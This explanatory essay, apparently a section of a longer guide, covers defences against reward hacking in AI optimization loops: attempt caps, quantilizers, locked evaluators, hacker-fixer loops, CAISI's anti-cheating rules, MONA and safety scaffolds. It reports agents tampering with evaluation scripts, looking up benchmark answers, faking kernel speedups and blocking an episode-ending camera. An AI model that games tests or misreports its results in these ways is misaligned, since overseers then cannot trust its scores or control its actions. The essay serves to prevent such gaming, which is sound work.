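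Reading a prompt also doesn't reliably reveal its effects. Most reviewers would probably have approved the instructions about cleaning up, and only test runs revealed the damage. An average score can hide such damage. When Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a scaffold for GLM-5.2 in *Evo-Bench*, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7 while the score on general-assistant tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. In one of Ursekar and colleagues' searches on Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 27 of 89 tasks both before and after, but it had gained six tasks and lost six others. Chance may account for some of those changes.

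Formal proofs can replace some of a reviewer's reading, provided that the search can't change what they prove. *L3M* (2026) describes a scaffold that agents can revise, with source code written in Lean, a proof-checking language. An agent could get a change past the checker by weakening a theorem or adding an assumption, without improving the system. The reviewer has less to read but must compare every theorem and assumption with the previous version.

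## How to limit the pressure or protect the score

The quickest fix for a loop that exploits flaws in its score is to run it less. Changing a limit takes a minute, while repairing an evaluator can take weeks and changing what a model learned to pursue requires more training.

### Caps and stopping rules

Capping the number of attempts helps whatever is wrong with the evaluator, because a rare exploit is less likely to appear in fewer attempts. If the sales-report model writes some exploit once in 1,000 programs, cutting a blind loop from 200 attempts to 20 lowers the chance of seeing it from 18 percent to 2 percent. The cap helps much less against stored reports, because they are far more common.

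The cap should be in code that the agent can't edit, which is how the VeRO software enforces its evaluation budget. But a cap prevents rare discoveries along with rare exploits. FunSearch needed about a million samples per result, and would probably have found nothing new with a cap of a thousand.

A stopping rule tries to use the scores themselves to limit the number of attempts. Yano and colleagues tested theirs on 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or programming problem. With the reward model that led to the most reward hacking, the rule beat ordinary best-of-*n* where extra attempts did harm, and it used fewer attempts. It did not improve accuracy where extra attempts kept helping. The rule never stops before 32 attempts because its formula is unreliable for small samples. This would be too late for the sales-report loop, where seven attempts was the best choice and 32 are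 worth about as much as one.

Softer selection also has limits. Khalaf and colleagues needed true rewards to tune it, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that it helped only modestly in choosing among 75 candidate actions for a robot.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a limit that comes with a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the actions' relative odds. It imitates the trusted distribution when *q* = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer as *q* approaches zero.

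Let γ(*a*) be the trusted probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so restricting the choice to it divides each probability there by *q* and sets all the others to zero. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that an action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

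With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline. The proof doesn't use the score, so the guarantee holds however bad the evaluator is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, since it can't make any output more than 100 times as likely either. The quantilizer scores slightly higher under that limit. Its choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of the model's outputs, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. An engineer could build a quantilizer by sampling 1,000 programs and picking at random from the ten that score highest. Each of those ten has a one in ten chance of being picked, so the limit is 1,000/10 = 100. This takes ten times as many calls as best-of-100 for a gain of half a percentile.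 *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, similarly argues that the gain grows only with the logarithm of 1/*q*, while the number of samples grows with 1/*q*, and that the method is unlikely to compete with training a larger model.

The choice of *q* matters a lot for the sales-report agent. Stored reports make up the top 2 percent of its programs, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 returns one every time. With *q* = 0.2, it returns one 10 percent of the time, which is the limit of 2 percent divided by 0.2. If a genuine program is again worth its percentile and a stored report is worth nothing, *q* = 0.2 gives an average worth of 0.80, a little better than the 0.74 from best-of-seven. But an engineer would need to know about the flaw to choose 0.2, and could then fix the timer instead.

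A more serious problem is that the guarantee allows up to 1/*q* times the harm already in the baseline. Suppose the model writes a program that wipes the company's disk once in 10,000 calls. If the company ran one unselected program every night, it would have a 3.6 percent chance of losing the disk within a year. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise the nightly chance to one in a hundred, and the yearly chance to 97 percent. The bound is useful only if catastrophes in the trusted distribution are much rarer than *q*, and nobody can confirm that by sampling a few thousand outputs. "Quantilizers and Generative Models" gives another reason to doubt that a language model's outputs deserve this trust. A model asked to write as a good and extremely capable person might, in a rare sample, write as a deceptive AI pretending to be such a person. A reply to the post considers an unsafe starting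 distribution a bigger problem than the filtering.

Agents also make many linked decisions. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately, a harmful pair can become 1/*q*² times as likely, or 10,000 times with *q* = 0.01. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* warns about this, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Sampling whole plans and quantilizing once would keep the limit at 100 times, but then the agent could not adjust its plan to what happens along the way.

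### Locking the evaluator

Caps and quantilizers don't change the evaluator. If an agent can edit the code that scores it, protecting that code is usually a better use of time than choosing *q*. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this kind of protection on agents that edit and run machine-learning code. In unlocked runs, the score came from an evaluation script in the agent's own folder. Locked runs used a clean copy stored elsewhere, so changes to the local script didn't affect the score.

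The prompt asked only for a better score, yet the agents tampered with the evaluation in half of the runs. Their reported scores were often well above the true ones without the lock, but no tampering succeeded once it was in place. The exact rate is hard to generalize. It was one half for both models, and the runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so perhaps one design tampered nearly every time and the other almost never. The study also covered only three tasks and two small, old models.

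Locking raised the median running time by roughly 25 to 31 percent, and by about 2 percent in control runs where the agent changed nothing. This slowdown would only slightly reduce the pressure from a search loop. With a 30 percent slowdown, a loop that could make 200 blind attempts in a night would make about 154, which reduces the pressure from 4.30 to 4.04 nats.

The lock doesn't stop an agent from reading the test data, as Atinafu and Cohen showed with scripted attacks that tried to do both:

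| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluator only | 0% | 100% |
| Blocked test data only | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The monitoring covered file access within the agent's main process and could miss reads by other programs the agent started. The lock also can't fix a score the evaluator calculates badly. The sales-report agent never touched its timing script, so storing the report would work just as well with that script locked.

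### Attacking the evaluator first

A developer can have an agent look for such flaws before the real work starts. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not read the tests' source code, but they found a way to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16 percent, including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The figure measures how many tasks have a loophole, and agents with ordinary instructions would probably exploit fewer loopholes.

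The team then built a loop to close the loopholes:

1. A hacker agent gets up to three tries at passing the tests without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer agent rewrites the tests to reject that exploit.
3. A solver agent attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes.
4. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

Inside the loop, the hacker can read the tests, and fixers share their repairs across tasks. Reading the tests helped the hacker find flaws that blind attacks missed. For example, KernelBench calculates speedup by comparing an agent's kernel with a reference program. One hacker slowed down the reference, and the evaluator reported a speedup of nearly 94,000 times. None of 49 blind attempts on that task found this exploit.

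All 100 KernelBench tasks in the study share one evaluator, so the team tested the repaired version on a single task. They collected 15 kinds of exploit from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try them in 133 attacks. The success rate fell from 62 percent to 0. Without hints, the rate fell from 76 percent to 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to 0 for Claude Opus 4.7. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so a weaker model with access to the tests can harden an evaluator against stronger ones. But an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. These figures would therefore miss an exploit that doubled the score, which a best-of-*n* loop could easily select.

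Closing loopholes can also cause an evaluator to reject honest solutions. On KernelBench, the team saved time by checking repairs against one stored solution instead of a solver agent. That solution didn't use the standard method of loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when a repair disabled that method. The loop's final evaluator rejected every honest kernel the two models had written. After the team relaxed two of the repairs, the evaluator accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest kernels and 92 percent of Opus's, and still blocked all the attacks. But when the team relaxed an earlier version in the same way, 61 percent of Gemini's unhinted attacks got through. The attacks should therefore be run again whenever a repair is loosened.

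The results were weaker on 77 more varied tasks from Terminal-Bench. The success rate fell from 50 percent to 39 percent for exploits from public reports, and from 39 percent to 17 percent for unhinted attacks. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 percent to 65 percent. On one task, new tests compared an agent's calculations with a reference and rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method. Some loopholes can't be fixed by changing the tests. For example, one task requires secure erasure of a file, but the tests run in a container where secure erasure can't be distinguished from ordinary deletion.

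### Rules and transcripts

CAISI, the center at NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its own logs and found cases of agents looking up solutions and gaming the grader. It now combines technical barriers with written rules and checks on whether agents follow them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists barriers such as keeping scoring files out of agents' reach, deleting leaked solutions and adding tests that agents don't know about. Coding evaluations run entirely offline, but cybersecurity evaluations let agents install software and visit approved sites because a real specialist would need to.

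Blocking the internet can also indicate how much an agent relied on it. NIST's *Background* to this advice cites Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15 percent.

CAISI found that its rules had sometimes been too loose and sometimes too strict. One prompt forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw. The new version lets them download the program's source code, as human researchers do, but not a published analysis or exploit. Overly strict rules make a model look less capable than it would be in practice. If nobody enforces the rules, models that break them have an advantage, so CAISI recommends discarding or failing those runs.

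Finding those runs means reading transcripts, which are too long for people to read in full. CAISI uses several AI reviewers. It starts with ones that flag too much, then checks the flags by hand and refines the reviewers' instructions. Reviewers were much better at recognizing an unintended solution when they were given the intended one. That is possible for benchmark tasks, but not for a search whose answer nobody knows yet. A company searching for faster programs can still tell reviewers what would count as cheating, such as keeping a finished report between runs.

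### Approving steps instead of outcomes

All these measures still reward an agent for its final score. Christiano's alternative is to reward steps that seem sensible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a version of this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. MONA changes the model's weights during training, so it doesn't limit a loop that someone later builds around the model.

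Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the action at step *t* credit for every reward that follows it. Leaving out any discount for delay, this is

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval of the action:

$$r_t + \text{approval}_t.$$

The overseer can think ahead when assigning credit for a step, but later outcomes don't change that credit. The model therefore gets no credit for setting up an exploit that succeeds in a later step, unless the overseer approves of the setup.

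In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the credit for writing the tests no longer depended on whether the program later passed them, and the problem largely disappeared. In a simpler grid game, an agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. The agent given ordinary training blocked the camera so it could push in more boxes, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one.

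The drawback of MONA is that the model learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. If a strange rewrite of the sales program would improve results three rounds later, an overseer who doesn't see how it would help gives it no credit. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as a program that stores its own report and gets a high score immediately. It would help against an exploit spread over two rounds, in which one round's program leaves a finished report on the disk for the next round's program to find.

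Step approval can also work in a scaffold with fixed weights, if a reviewer judges each step before it runs. The pressure on the reviewer's mistakes depends heavily on how the code uses those judgments. If the code always picks the reviewer's favorite step, as in the 20-step tree search, it can apply 58.6 nats. If the reviewer only rejects bad steps and accepts nine in ten of the model's proposals, each step adds −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats, and all 20 add about 2.1. The 2.1 figure assumes that the model never learns why the reviewer rejected a step. If the prompt included explanations, the model could learn to write steps that sound acceptable.

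### Scaffolds that protect

The code around a model can also block the model's harmful actions. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-designed scaffold that filters incoming text, checks each proposed action, limits which tools the agent can use, and restores an earlier state after an attack. On average, the scaffold lowered the rate of unsafe behavior by about 38 percent and the success rate of attacks by about 42 percent.

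Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, had software search for a different protective scaffold for each model and type of work. A designer agent writes a safety policy and the code that enforces it. A separate critic, which never sees the test cases, rejects rules that an attacker could avoid by renaming a file or rephrasing a request. The search then scores useful work as well as resistance to attack, since a scaffold that refused everything would be perfectly safe. These are the averages on held-out tasks for five models in three kinds of work:

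| | No protection | EvoSafeHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from the user that succeeded | 50.9% | 12.6% |
| Attacks hidden in files, messages or tool results that succeeded | 40.4% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 83.1% | 79.8% |

Some results were worse than the averages. When DeepSeek V4-Flash worked with files, harmful requests still succeeded 74 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

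The better scaffolds mostly checked actions against what the user had asked for, which doesn't require recognizing an attack. In one finance test, hidden text turned an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The scaffold didn't detect the text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy. The amount of protection needed also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well with reminders and review by another copy of itself, while GLM-5 needed fixed rules that blocked dangerous commands and that the model couldn't override. A company that switches models may therefore end up with the wrong protection.

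All these tests involve hostile outsiders or users. An agent that games its own score has received no hostile instruction, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether their scaffolds would stop it. Checking actions against the request might also help here. But a request like "Make the report faster" doesn't obviously rule out storing the result, so someone would have to write that rule.

### Can a protective scaffold overfit?

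The critic in EvoSafeHarness exists to prevent the search from overfitting to the benchmark. Li and colleagues repeated three of their searches without it, scoring scaffolds by the percentage of tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The winning scaffolds scored at least as well as before on the tasks that guided the search, but on held-out tasks they lost 19.5 points on average, and 31 points in file-system work. An audit of the code found more than twice as many rules tied to particular names or phrases from the benchmark. Three searches is a small number, but the audit supports the explanation that the scaffolds had overfitted to the benchmark.

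With the critic, the results held up better on a second benchmark, which had unfamiliar tools and longer tasks. The team moved scaffolds to it unchanged, and the agents completed 75 percent of the tasks while no attack succeeded. The team also let an attacker revise each attack up to 16 times, in effect a search against the scaffold. This raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 10.7 to 17.9 percent. Sixteen independent tries at the original rate would have raised it to 84 percent, so most of the remaining weakness seems to lie in particular tasks.

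The critic is also an evaluator. It sends rejected rules back for revision, and with enough revisions the designer may find a rule that only looks general, which a held-out test would reveal.

Overfitting can also remove protection, because the search deletes defenses that don't improve the score. In one telecom scaffold, it dropped a general safety policy that had stopped no additional attacks and had lowered useful work by 10 points. That was sensible if the tests covered the attacks that matter. But the search would also have deleted a defense against an untested attack, since that defense wouldn't have improved the score either.

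People can also fit a hand-designed scaffold to their own tests. Lin and colleagues report that SafeHarness preserves useful work, but in Li and colleagues' comparison its score for useful work fell by 16.8 points. Some of that drop may reflect how a rival team set SafeHarness up.

### The sales-report agent, redesigned

The engineer can now combine several of these measures. The figures in the last column are invented, like the earlier timings:

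| Change | What it protects against | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 20 rounds instead of five runs of 40 | Rare exploits that only a long search would find | About 2 seconds per report |
| One timed run on each of three months' files, with an empty disk and a fresh process every time | Stored reports, and programs that suit only March | About 7 seconds per report |
| The timer and tests in an account that the agent can't use | Changes to the scoring code | Some search time each night |
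| A reviewer that reads each new fastest program and can stop the run | Gaming that the timer misses | Some nights without a result |
| Three other months' files, timed once at the end | Overfitting to the files used in the search | Three files that could have guided the search |

The 2 seconds come from having only one run. If the running times of the final programs have a standard deviation of 2 seconds across runs, the fastest of five programs will on average be about 2.3 seconds faster than the program from a single run. An engineer who trusts the new timer might reasonably go back to five runs.

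The 7 seconds are harder to recover. Last year's sales don't change, so a program could legitimately keep a sorted copy on the disk and save 7 seconds every month. The new timer starts with an empty disk and doesn't measure this saving, so the search will probably discard the idea. The engineer could let programs keep old sales data, but would then have to check that they keep nothing else.

The reviewer stops the run instead of asking for a revision, so that the loop can't search for ways past it. A single false alarm therefore ends an honest run. If the reviewer wrongly flags one honest program in fifty and reads ten in a night, it will stop about 18 percent of honest runs.

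Suppose the redesigned loop produces a program that takes 27 seconds, the best held-out time the old loop reached. A longer search that didn't game the score and could keep data on the disk might have reached 18 seconds, so the redesign may make the company wait about 9 seconds longer each month. Even so, the report arrives 6 seconds sooner than with the program the old loop returned.
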